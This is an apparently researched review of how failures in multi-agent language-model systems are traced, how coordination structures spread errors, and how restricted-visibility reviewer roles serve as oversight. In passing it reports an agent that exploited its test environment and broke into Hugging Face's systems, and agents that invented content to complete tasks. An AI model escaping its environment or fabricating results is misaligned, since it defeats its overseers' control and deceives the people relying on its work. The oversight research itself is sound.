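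Results for pairs may also not extend to groups. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026) measured how far language models adjust their opinions to those of others. Across 15 models, those influenced more by one other agent tended to respond less to a group, though the evidence was only suggestive (p = 0.07). That study measured influence, not synergy, but it is a reason for caution about Riedl's pair test. In their summary of the guessing experiment, Riedl and Rosas locate the synergy in pairs of agents and not in trios. That claim is narrower than the original paper's finding of synergy in trios under all three conditions.

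Riedl and Rosas also distinguish behaviour from the mechanism that produces it. A high score describes a pattern in the outputs, which might come from something other than coordination, such as a shared cue or a trend over time. They recommend randomly varying one suspected cause, for example a prompt or the presence of a component, and measuring the effect. They also advise researchers to first test their calculations on simple cases with known answers, including the exclusive-or.

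## Finding the component at fault in a failed run

When a run fails, a developer usually wants to know which component to repair and what it did wrong. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) blame the failure on a decisive mistake, meaning one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, they blame the earliest.

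Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the same run with the mistake at step t corrected. The decisive step is

t\* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }

and the component that acted at step t\* is at fault.

### Two rules of blame

TraceElephant, a collection of failed runs published in April 2026, uses a different rule. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) places the fault at the earliest step after which the run can no longer succeed. If a later component has the job of catching an early mistake and misses it, that component is at fault rather than the one that made the mistake.

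The correction rule (Zhang, Yin and colleagues) and the recovery rule (Chen and colleagues) can give different results whenever a system has a checker. Suppose the research assistant's designers give its checker the housing report and tell it to compare definitions. The orchestrator asks for "figures and notes", but the summariser still drops the footnote, and the checker approves the answer.

| Component | Mistake | Would correcting it save the run? | Can the run still succeed afterwards? |
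|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser | Drops the footnote | Yes | Yes, if the checker does its job |
| Checker | Misses the change of definition | Yes | No |

The summariser is at fault under the correction rule, because its mistake came first. The checker is at fault under the recovery rule, though it would not be in the original example, where it never received the report.

Both answers are useful for repairs. A better summariser would prevent this kind of omission, while a better checker might also catch other components' errors. But the recovery rule works only if someone can say which errors each component was supposed to catch. That is easy in a fixed workflow and much harder when an orchestrator creates the roles during the run.

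Other benchmarks define the fault differently. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) adds the rule that an instruction is at fault if it already contains the decisive error and the recipient simply carries it out. In the original rent example, this rule would probably move the fault from the summariser to the orchestrator, which had asked for "figures only". *Failure as a Process* (2026) marks three points in each run. In one example, a coding agent makes the decisive error at step 4, can no longer recover after step 7, and shows the first visible sign of trouble at step 14. A method that outputs "step 4" could therefore be marked right on one benchmark and wrong on another.

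### What outputs alone leave out

The first benchmark for this task was Who&When, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues released in 2025. It has 184 failures from 127 systems. In 126 of the failures, a program had assembled a team of agents for the task, and the logs average about nine steps. The other 58 come from a hand-built system, Magentic-One, and their logs average about 52 steps. Three experts spent 84 hours in total labelling the failures and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The best automated method for identifying the component at fault was right 53.5% of the time. A different method was best at identifying the step at fault, and it was right 14.2% of the time.

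The logs record what each agent wrote but not everything it read. Chen and colleagues examined all 184 failures and judged that in at least 21% of them a developer could not reliably find the fault from outputs alone. In the rent example, a log without the summariser's instructions would show a housing report going in and only figures coming out, so a reader would naturally blame the summariser for doing what the orchestrator had asked.

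### TraceElephant

Chen and colleagues ran three systems on public test tasks and kept the 220 failures from 380 runs. Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team for each task, produced 85 of them. Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a fixed set of specialists, produced 91. The other 44 came from SWE-Agent, a single agent that uses tools to edit code.

A program placed between each system and its language model recorded every request and reply, so the researchers did not have to alter the systems. For each step, the trace includes:

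- the step's number and the component that acted
- everything the component received, including the task, earlier messages and any context the system added
- the component's output
- any recorded tool call, with its arguments, result and status

The trace also has metadata about the whole run: the task, the agents with their prompts and tools, and the system's design and code. Each trace comes with a working copy of the system, so a developer can rerun it from a chosen step.

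Three annotators with experience of debugging such systems first labelled the failures independently. Even with nearly everything on record, they did not always identify the same fault. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.72 on the component and 0.64 on the step. They then settled their differences by discussion.

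Chen and colleagues compared five ways of using a language model to find the fault. In the main test, they used GPT-4o and also gave it the correct answer to the task or, for SWE-Agent, the results of the software tests.

| Method | How it works | Correct component | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | Reads the whole trace in one prompt | 62.2% | 28.1% |
| Binary search | Picks the half that contains the error, then repeats | 38.9% | 12.9% |
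| Step by step | Reads forward and stops at the first step it judges to be the error | 60.9% | 16.7% |
| Static agent | Looks up the inputs and outputs of steps as it needs them | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Dynamic agent | Does the same, then re-runs the system from the steps it suspects | 66.7% | 33.3% |

A score of 30% is low but far above guessing, because a run has many candidate steps. *ReCast* (2026), which tests a later method on the benchmark's two multi-agent systems, reports an average of 25.1 per run.

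The researchers then removed parts of the record from the static agent.

| What the static agent could see | Correct component | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

Without inputs and metadata, it did little better than the methods tested on Who&When a year earlier. Removing them hurt its ability to identify the faulty step much more than its ability to identify the faulty component. This makes sense because a component's outputs often show that it went wrong, but telling whether the error began there or came from elsewhere requires its inputs.

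Re-running the system helped only slightly. The percentages imply that the dynamic agent found the right step in 73 of the 220 failures, six more than the static agent. For up to three suspected steps, the dynamic agent changes the request that the component received to steer the component away from the mistake, then checks the next three steps for improvement without finishing the run. Chen and colleagues chose this limit because many failures come from the system's design, so one correction might not lead to success, and because longer re-runs add random variation. The re-run therefore tests only whether behaviour improves locally, but applying the correction rule requires knowing whether the correction would have saved the run.

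In Magentic-One, late errors were much easier to locate than early ones. The predicted step was right 52% of the time when the decisive step was in the last third of the run, 19% when it was in the middle third, and 8% when it was in the first third. The decisive steps in this system were concentrated early. Chen and colleagues suggest that early errors, such as a bad division of the task, show up only after later work has failed. If so, mistakes in the coordination layer are among the hardest to trace.

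### One agent or several

The static agent was only slightly better at finding faults in the two multi-agent systems than in the single agent, which gives little support to the idea that dividing a system into agents makes faults easier to find. It identified the right component in 67.1% of failures for Captain-Agent, 67.0% for Magentic-One and 63.6% for SWE-Agent, the single agent. It identified the right step in 30.6%, 30.8% and 29.6%, respectively.

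This is weak evidence that the division makes no difference. With only 44 failures, the margin of error for SWE-Agent is about 14 percentage points. SWE-Agent also repairs software, while the others mostly answer questions. And the benchmark treats functions such as planning and tool use as SWE-Agent's components, although one agent performs them all.

SWE-Agent also logs every action it takes, so the comparison is between two kinds of system that both leave a trace. It doesn't show how either would compare with a single model that did everything internally. Removing the inputs and metadata lowered the static agent's step accuracy by 13 points, while the gap between the architectures was about one point. On these figures, what a system records matters more for tracing its failures than how many agents it has.

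### Methods since August 2026

Several newer methods reconstruct how information moved through a run before looking for the fault. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) use a model to map which steps relied on which others and pick out suspects. The model then judges whether correcting each suspect would have made the run succeed. This judgment is a prediction, since neither method runs the system again.

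*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) uses the traces that coordination leaves. It starts from the final answer and works backwards through handoffs between agents and through figures or phrases that recur in several steps. It then gives a model detailed records of the linked steps and a brief outline of the whole run. The method in *LongRCA Bench* also uses handoffs, comparing each suspicious step with the instruction before it.

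Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply asked recent models to find the faulty step. The table gives each source's best step accuracy across the models it tested.

| Source | Who&When, generated teams | Who&When, hand-built system | LongRCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LongRCA Bench* (August) | – | – | 24.1% |
| *DCFA* (September) | 53.2% | 24.1% | – |
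| Liao and colleagues (October) | 50.0% | 32.8% | – |
| Zheng and colleagues, prompting only (October) | 52.4% | 39.3% | – |
| *CoLFA* (November) | 54.8% | 32.8% | 23.6% |

Scores on Who&When have risen well above 14.2%, and simply prompting a strong model now works about as well as the specialised methods. The prompting test was small, though. Its percentages imply 63 and 28 runs, so 39.3% is 11 out of 28. Long runs are still difficult to diagnose. The 1,140 failures in LongRCA average 156 steps, with a median of 48 steps between the decisive error and the end of the run.

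Small differences in the table mean little. The methods in *DCFA* and *CoLFA* had access to the correct answers to the Who&When tasks, while Liao and colleagues' method did not. Results can also change a lot with the underlying model. CHIEF, an earlier method with a published score of 29.3% on the hand-built system, scored 10% and 14% when Luo and colleagues re-ran it with two other models. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that the position of the labelled step is the main confound in such scores. If annotators usually find the error near the start, a method can score well by guessing early steps. The paper therefore reports only the gain over a baseline that uses position alone.

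Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* that models reading long logs settle too early on a plausible explanation. They collected 50 failures whose logs had a median length of 286,000 tokens, and asked a model to keep challenging its answer by looking for evidence it had not yet read. After four rounds, Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 0.471 to 0.608 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.479 when it was simply asked to reconsider. On the short Who&When runs, there was little left to read, and the extra rounds often changed a right answer to a wrong one.

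Human investigators also have trouble finding the component at fault. Raj and colleagues cite a security incident in which an agent driven by OpenAI models exploited weaknesses in its test environment and then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators analysed more than 70,000 messages and files, and on each new pass they found evidence they had missed before.

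When Luo and colleagues gave a model the complete text of every step in the LongRCA runs, instead of only the text they had selected, its accuracy fell from 23.6% to 19.3% and it used more than twice as many tokens. This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding that leaving out inputs hurts. The record has to contain the evidence, but a model may find it more easily in a well-chosen part.

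### Signals inside the model

Zheng and colleagues also looked for signs of the faulty step inside seven small open models. They used linear probes, which are formulas trained to read a property from a model's internal numbers. The probe scores each step as w · x + b, where x is the model's internal state at the end of that step. The step with the highest score is the predicted faulty step.

The probes did much better than the models' own answers. With the best of three prompts, Qwen 7B, for example, named the right step in 14.3% of runs by generated teams, while a probe on the same model reached 47.6%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models encode information about the fault that they fail to express.

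Some attention heads, the parts of a model that draw on earlier text, tend to focus on the faulty step, and others strongly influence which step number the model writes. Feeding the step that the first group focused on into the second raised Qwen 7B's score to 30.2% without further training.

The probe's success may overstate how well the models themselves detect errors. The researchers trained it on labelled runs from the same benchmark, and a model's internal state usually carries some information about position, so the probe might have partly learned where annotators tend to place errors. Comparing it with a probe that receives only the step's position would help test this. Large frontier models may not show the same gap between probing and asking directly, since they already score about as well when asked directly as the probes do on small models.

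### Whether every failure has a culprit

Weak methods explain part of the low scores, since better methods have clearly helped. Missing records explain another part, at least on Who&When. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) tests this directly by planting a fault and checking whether the visible trace is enough to distinguish the fault's origin from its later symptoms. Even with full records, however, the static agent on TraceElephant failed to identify the faulty step about 70% of the time.

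Human disagreement suggests that methods still fall short partly because the question is ambiguous. When two people independently labelled the same LongRCA failure, they chose the same component 66.1% of the time and the same step only 40.3% of the time. In 38.1% of cases, the steps they chose were more than 20 apart. It is therefore more realistic to compare the best method's 24.1% with 40.3% than with 100%, although 40.3% is not a strict ceiling because the final labels came from a longer review. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that a model's answers vary across repeated attempts in much the same way as experts' answers differ from one another, and argues that a failure can have several plausible explanations.

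Failure labels can hide cases where no single component is at fault. Under Who&When's guidelines, annotators had to choose one agent even if none had made an obvious mistake, so every failure in the collection is attributed to an agent. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) describes "diffuse" failures, in which no single mistake is decisive, and notes that analyses of first mistakes leave them out.

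The correction rule becomes unclear when errors combine. Suppose the summariser drops the footnote about rents and the search tool also fetches wages for the wrong city, and either error alone would make the answer wrong. If an overseer corrects only one, the run still fails, so neither is decisive. Zhang, Yin and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that correcting one step makes the later steps correct too. The earlier error is then decisive, but only because the assumption removes the later one. Liao and colleagues instead let the run continue from the correction, which could leave no decisive step.

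When several steps contribute to a failure, *DCFA* chooses the one whose correction would reduce the failure most. In one Who&When run, three agents had to find a missing character in a short program. The web agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, the orchestrator passed them on unchecked at step 9, and the assistant made up a solution at step 12. *DCFA* selects step 12, which is a reasonable priority for repairs, but a developer who fixed only the assistant would leave the other two weaknesses in place.

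Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, replaced the single label with a measurement. They returned a coding agent to many points in its failed runs and let it continue repeatedly from each one. This gives V(hₜ), the probability of success from the situation after step t. The loss at step t is

Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ)

In a failed run, the agent's chance of success falls from its starting value to zero, and each step can be blamed in proportion to the drop at that step. If the chance starts at 60% and falls to 50% at step 5, 10% at step 12 and zero at step 20, those steps account for a sixth, two thirds and a sixth of the failure, respectively. Shen and colleagues call a failure a cliff if one step accounts for at least half the total loss, and erosion if none does.

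The researchers compared these curves with the answers of four OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, on 47 failed runs. The chance of success did not drop at 66% of the steps that the models labelled as the first mistake, and only seven of 188 answers named the step with the largest drop. Restarting the agent at a point chosen from the curves raised expected success from 44% to 57%, whereas restarting where a model had placed the mistake brought no gain. The chance of success also did not drop at five of the ten labels from a human annotator that the researchers tested.

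The models looked for visible mistakes, which may be harmless if the agent usually recovers from them, so misreading was probably not the only reason they did badly. GPT-6 Astra also reported a mistake in eight of ten successful runs. More than two thirds of the four models' labels were on erosion failures, where no single step accounts for most of the loss.

The method has practical limits. Each curve took an average of 331 continuations, and about a quarter of the runs could not be reconstructed exactly. Shen and colleagues also studied one agent working alone. With several agents, a drop in V would show when the chance of success fell, but an overseer would still have to decide whether to repair the component that acted at that step or the one that instructed it. *ASCon* (2026) allows for more than one faulty agent by asking for a set of them, each with its own faulty steps and types of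 failure.

An overseer with many failed runs may need less accuracy on each one. On Who&When's hand-built system, all three of the original methods identified the agent that was most often at fault, even though they were wrong about many individual runs. This could help a developer decide which component to work on first. But a method can easily match this pattern without tracing any failures. On LongRCA, always naming the component most often at fault in each group of tasks gives 40.3% accuracy, compared with 51.1% for the benchmark's own method.

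## How errors spread under different coordination structures

A mistake does more damage when other components build on it. How often that happens depends partly on which components exchange messages and which check results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared five coordination structures using the same tools and prompts. The figures below come from the paper's 2026 revision.

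### Who may message whom

The simplest structure is a single agent that does the whole task. In an independent team, several agents work separately and send their results to an aggregator, which joins them without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator exchanges messages with each agent, but the agents cannot message one another. In a decentralised team, all the agents can message one another, and they debate in rounds to reach a consensus. A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also allows some messages between agents.

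Kim and colleagues give formulas for how the work grows. Here n is the number of agents, k the number of steps an agent takes at a time, r the number of rounds an orchestrator leads, d the number of debate rounds, and p the number of rounds of messages between peers.

| Structure | Permitted messages | Calls to a model | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | None | k | 0 |
| Independent | Each agent to the aggregator | nk + 1 | 1 |
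| Centralised | Between the orchestrator and each agent | rnk + r | rn |
| Decentralised | Between all agents | dnk + 1 | dn |
| Hybrid | As in a centralised team, plus some between peers | rnk + r + p | rn, plus those between peers |

The formulas show how the totals grow but leave out constant factors. With ten agents and three rounds, a centralised team and a decentralised one each send about 30 messages. But in the decentralised team's debate, nine agents read each message, for a total of about 270 readings, and an overseer must watch 45 pairs of agents instead of ten links to an orchestrator.

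In the experiments, the number of turns (rounds of reasoning and reply by a model) grew faster than the number of agents. Kim and colleagues fitted the curve T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)¹·⁷²⁴, where T is the number of turns and n the number of agents. It predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. They fitted it to averages that mix different structures, so it is only a rough guide.

### Where a team helped

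The study covers 260 configurations, each combining a model, a structure and a benchmark. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The strongest was GPT-5, so all nine are well behind current models. Teams normally had three agents, plus an orchestrator in the structures that use one. The researchers allowed a single agent more steps than each member of a team, to even out the budgets.

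The table shows how often a single agent succeeded, and how much better or worse two kinds of team did relative to it.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
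| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

The finance questions divided well and were, in Simon's terms, much closer to nearly decomposable than the PlanCraft tasks. One agent could study regulation and news, another a company's official filings, and a third its operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent made a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the blocks into place and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to do the crafting.

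Across all team types and all six benchmarks, performance changed by an average of −0.3%. The most reliable pattern was that teams helped less when a single agent already did well, and the break-even point was a single-agent success rate of about 45%. Terminal-Bench is an exception, but it had only 20 tasks per configuration, so each result has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. *ToMAS* (2026) reviews earlier research and also concludes that the simpler system generally performs better when costs are equal.

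Kim and colleagues used their results to build a formula that predicts the best structure. It was right for 87% of the configurations they held back for testing. For three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, it predicted the hybrid every time, but the hybrid was never the best.

The comparison itself calls for caution, because the token budgets can't have matched on every measure. Kim and colleagues report that all the structures used the same number of reasoning tokens. But they also report about three times as many successes per thousand tokens for the single agent as for the centralised team, although the two had almost the same success rate.

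The other reason comes from Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), who argue in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that most such studies confuse structure with access to information. Three agents searching at once may do better than one simply because they find more documents. Kim and colleagues gave every structure the same tools, but the final decisions may still have rested on different information. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov turned off web search and compared five set-ups of one model on 100 forecasting questions. No difference between any two set-ups remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

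### How much each structure multiplied errors

Kim and colleagues report "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones, compared with 1 for a single agent.

| Structure | Success rate | Turns per task | Extra turns | Error amplification | Failure rate relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | – | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 58% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
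| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 263% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 285% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 515% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

It would be natural to take 17.2 to mean that independent teams give 17 times as many wrong answers. That is impossible, since a single agent already fails 53.4% of the time. The figure is an estimate, based on the tokens in the traces, of how much extra work results when coordination fails. The last column compares actual failure rates. An independent team fails 63.0% of the time, and 63.0 divided by 53.4 is 1.18. (Kim and colleagues put this ratio at roughly 1.1 to 1.3 for teams, slightly higher than their average success rates imply.)

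Error amplification also didn't help to explain performance once the researchers accounted for other differences between the structures (p = 0.66). This is weak evidence that it doesn't matter, because they gave each structure a single error amplification value for all six benchmarks. The analysis could therefore hardly separate the spread of errors from other differences between structures such as a debate and a hierarchy.

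A central orchestrator's checks reduced omissions, in which an agent ignores something established earlier, more than they reduced contradictions or numerical errors. The rate of omissions was 24.1% in independent teams and 8.3% in centralised ones, compared with 16.8% and 9.1% for contradictions and 23.2% and 18.3% for numerical errors. Checking also introduced coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, which cannot happen in independent teams. Their rate was 1.8% in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones.

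Centralised teams succeeded 9.3 percentage points more often than independent teams but took 2.4 times as many turns. They took nearly four times as many turns as a single agent and did no better on average. On most of these tasks, then, the orchestrator mainly made up for losses caused by using a team. Checking may not explain all of the gain over independent teams, because an orchestrator also decides how to divide the task. Decentralised teams, whose members check one another through debate, did about as well as centralised teams in about the same number of turns.

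### Ten steps and a checker

Checking can make a multi-step task much more reliable. Suppose a task has ten steps, each of which succeeds 95% of the time, and a single uncorrected error spoils the answer. Without checking, 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, of runs succeed. If a checker catches and repairs four errors in five, the chance of a lasting error falls from 5% to 1% per step, and 0.99¹⁰, or 90%, of runs succeed. If the checker also raises false alarms that spoil 1% of the correct steps, 82% of runs succeed.

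Now suppose there are no false alarms, but the orchestrator shortens each result before passing it on. At each of the nine handovers, it has a 3% chance of dropping or distorting a detail that a later step needs. A checker that sees only the shortened version misses all of these errors because it has no original to compare it with. If it can open the original, it might catch four in five, as it does with other errors.

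| Set-up | Calculation | Runs that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| No checker, full results passed on | 0.95¹⁰ | 60% |
| Checker, full results passed on | 0.99¹⁰ | 90% |
| Checker sees only the summaries | 0.99¹⁰ × 0.97⁹ | 69% |
| Checker can open the originals | 0.99¹⁰ × 0.994⁹ | 86% |

Summaries that are 97% reliable therefore cancel most of the checker's benefit. The research assistant in the rent example had the third set-up, since its checker never received the housing report. These figures assume that errors are independent, which is optimistic if the checker runs on the same model as the components it checks.

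### What a summary leaves out

A better model further down the chain cannot solve this problem. If X is a document, S a summary made from it and Y a fact that a later step needs, then

I(S; Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is mutual information, as in Riedl's tests. The summary can carry at most as much information about the fact as the document did. A later component that needs a missing detail has to go back to the document or find the detail elsewhere.

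Distortion is harder to notice than omission. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe messages between language models that drift in meaning from round to round, although no single step contains an obvious error. If an orchestrator wrongly tells ten subagents that the rent figures for 2015 and 2025 are comparable, all ten reports may build on that claim, and their agreement will look like confirmation. In a decentralised team, an agent that had read the footnote could correct the others directly, but they might not accept the correction. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite research in which debate between models suppressed correct minority views.

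*Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an orchestrator that delegates a financial risk assessment and receives the answer "Low Risk". Current agent communication protocols give the orchestrator no built-in way to demand proof of which data the subagent analysed. Sending everything would fill long chains of delegation with leftover conversation. A short summary with a link to each source would be a reasonable compromise if something downstream opens the links.

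### Failures of organisation

Kim and colleagues based their error types on a taxonomy from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). The paper's latest version covers 1,642 traces from seven frameworks for building multi-agent systems. It sorts the failures into 14 types in three categories, and a language model applied the labels.

| Category | Share of failures | Example |
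|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | An agent repeats steps it has already completed |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | A conversation starts again from the beginning |
| Verification | 24% | A check is missing or superficial |

Cemri and colleagues argue that many of these failures come from how the system is organised rather than from a weak component. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite a figure of 79% for failures of specification and coordination. The first two categories in the latest version add up to 76%, but the labels alone cannot establish the cause. For example, repeating a step counts as a failure of system design, but a better model might have detected the repetition and stopped.

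Experiments that change the organisation but keep the same model are better evidence. In two such redesigns, Cemri and colleagues raised success by 9.4 and 15.6 percentage points. This shows that organisation matters, though a stronger model might have helped as much. They also found that many systems already had a verifier that made only superficial checks, such as whether a program compiles. Such a verifier would catch far fewer than four in five errors.

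A side experiment by Kim and colleagues is consistent with this. On BrowseComp-Plus, a centralised team scored 34% when every agent was GPT-5, 37% when every agent was Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 17% when Gemini directed GPT-5 subagents. Neither model was a weak component, so the problem was presumably in how they worked together. This is a single result on 100 tasks, but the drop is too large to be chance.

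The share of failures in each category of the taxonomy also depends on the kind of system studied. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), Cemri and colleagues' traces came from systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. When each agent keeps its own context, some of the listed failures, including repeated steps and lost conversation history, do not arise. Other failures appear, which the taxonomy lacks because they require agents with private information or different owners.

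*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) concludes that checking each component cannot replace checking the whole system, because interactions can cause accidents even when every part works as designed. In the rent example, checking the final answer against the original report would have revealed the error.

### Whether a hierarchy is easier to audit

If peers can check one another about as well as an orchestrator can, the case for a hierarchy must rest on something other than performance. Xiong and colleagues argue that supervision by an orchestrator "localizes responsibility and makes oversight tractable", whereas exchange between peers is harder to audit.

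Xiong and colleagues cite three sources for this part of their argument: the papers that introduced MetaGPT and AutoGen, two frameworks for building teams of agents, and the specification of A2A, a protocol that lets agents delegate tasks to one another. All three describe designs, and none is a study of auditing. Xiong and colleagues also acknowledge that they synthesise architectural patterns and did no benchmarking of their own. Their claim is therefore an engineering judgement and needs to be assessed on its reasoning.

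The reasoning is partly sound. An overseer of a centralised team knows where to find every assignment, and the number of links grows only in proportion to the number of agents. But when teams are small, the overseer may have about as much to read in a centralised team as in a decentralised one. Multiplying Kim and colleagues' averages gives about 11 messages per task for both centralised teams (0.39 messages per turn over 27.7 turns) and decentralised teams (0.41 over 26.1).

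A single record also does not require a single decision-maker. Engineers could have a program copy every message between peers into one log, in order, so that an overseer could read the whole exchange in one place. The log would not make any component responsible for the result. That matters when someone has to answer for a failure, although the component held responsible need not be the one that caused it.

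A hierarchy can also hide agents' work from the orchestrator. If an orchestrator supervises ten managers and each manager supervises ten workers, it receives ten reports on the work of 100 agents, and any of those reports might be as uninformative as "Low Risk". Xiong and colleagues themselves point out that A2A lets agents keep their plans, tools and prompts private, which makes failures harder to diagnose whichever agent is in charge. They also consider pipelines, in which work passes through fixed stages, often easier to evaluate because the boundaries between stages are clear. This suggests that clear boundaries and complete records may matter more for auditing than having an orchestrator.

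The claim would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could plant the same faults in centralised and decentralised teams working on the same tasks, give auditors the full traces, and measure how many faults they find and how long it takes. They could then repeat the test with only the orchestrator's record, which is what an overseer with little time would probably read. TraceElephant did not compare a hierarchy with a team of peers, so it doesn't settle the matter. However, early errors were hard to trace even in Magentic-One, which has an orchestrator.

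## A writing system that uses separated roles as a check

Designers can build some checking into a system by limiting what each component can see. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a document-writing system based on this principle. The system is the strongest case so far for using modular structure as oversight.

### Who sees what

The Perseverance Composition Engine has seven agents, all running on Claude 4.5 models. Four of them handle requests, routing, filing and memory. The other three write and review:

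| Agent | What it can see | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Composer | The task, the sources and earlier feedback | Writes and revises the draft |
| Corroborator | The task, the sources and the draft | Rejects any draft that contains an unsupported claim |
| Critic | The task and the draft, but not the sources | Scores the draft from 0 to 100 |

Each draft goes to the Corroborator first. If it passes, the Critic scores it. A draft that scores below about 85 goes back to the Composer with comments.

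Each restriction guards against a different weakness. The Composer cannot approve its own work, because writers tend to read their own drafts generously. The Corroborator compares claims with evidence and ignores style, so fluent writing does not help a made-up claim pass. The Critic has to read as an outsider would, because a reviewer who knows the sources may fill a gap in the argument from memory without noticing.

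In the rent example, the Corroborator would have had a good chance of noticing the footnote because it had the housing report. The Critic would probably have approved "Yes, rents rose faster than wages" because the sentence is clear and answers the question. Withholding the sources from one reviewer is therefore safe only if another reviewer has them.

### From accounting rules to code

In a well-run accounts department, the person who prepares a payment cannot also approve it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) traces this rule, called separation of duties, from accounting to modern security standards. Waites adds other human precedents, including blind peer review and the barriers banks place between their advisory and trading divisions. All of these rely on people following the rules, because a reviewer can guess who wrote a paper and a banker can talk to a colleague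 in the other division.

Waites's system instead restricts the Critic in code. The Critic has no function for listing source documents, so no instruction can make it open them. But Waites describes the Critic's access inconsistently. One passage gives it a function for listing feedback documents, which include the Corroborator's reports, while a table limits it to the draft and the task. If the Critic can read those reports, they may reveal what the sources contain.

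Adding agents does not by itself separate duties. *AuthorityLens* (2026) distinguishes replicating authority, which lets more agents complete an action alone, from separating it, which requires several to act together. A second Corroborator would make the system stricter if a draft needed both approvals, but more lenient if either approval were enough. Separation also fails when agents can approve one another's requests. In Waites's system, a fixed workflow sends drafts to the reviewers, and the Composer cannot bypass them.

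Because the roles are fixed, the recovery rule for finding faults is easy to apply here. Under that rule, any unsupported claim that reached the final document would count as the Corroborator's error.

### What 474 projects can show

The system ran 474 writing projects while Waites was developing the paper, and the core writing loop cost about $149 in model fees. It completed 327 of the projects (69%). Another 86 failed, 60 ended early and one was still running. Projects took an average of 4.3 rounds to reach approval.

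The Corroborator reviewed 733 documents and classed 381 of them (52%) as fabricated. A single unsupported claim is enough for a document to get that label, even though the claim may be true. The Corroborator once rejected six drafts in a row about the system's own memory. Some claims in those drafts exaggerated what the system could do, but others described real features that the documentation didn't cover. The problem went away when the documentation improved, with no change to the system.

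Waites argues that the nearly even split between passes and rejections shows quality control, but random verdicts would produce the same split. To measure the Corroborator's accuracy, people would have to check a sample of its passes and rejections. Its individual objections are better evidence of quality control. For instance, it flagged one draft for presenting a single use of a feature, made at a user's request, as routine behaviour.

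The headline improvement of 79% is the average percentage rise in the Critic's own scores across 98 projects. A draft that goes from 30 to 90 therefore counts as a 200% improvement, while one that goes from 75 to 90 counts as 20%. The average rise was 24.9 points.

Some of that rise would occur even if revision achieved nothing. Suppose the Critic's score for any draft were equally likely to be 60, 70, 80 or 90. First scores would average 75. The system stops once a draft reaches 85, so every final score would be 90. The average project would take four rounds, and scores would rise by 15 points with no improvement in the writing. The real rise was larger, and the Composer received specific comments, so revision probably helped. Independent judges could measure how much by comparing first and last drafts without knowing which was which.

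### From invention to refusal

The most striking result comes from a task the system could not honestly complete. The Composer had to summarise the themes, main authors and theories in a literature review, but its only source was the record of a partly failed search, with titles, authors' names and fragments of text.

| Round | What the Composer produced | Corroborator | Critic's score |
|---|---|---|---|
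| 1 | Invented themes and theories | Rejected | – |
| 2 | A request for clarification, with no document | Rejected | – |
| 3 | A plain list of the publications | Passed | 28 |
| 4 | A refusal to invent themes, with four alternatives | Passed | 85 |
| 5 | A fuller refusal, with ways to prevent the problem | Passed | 92 |

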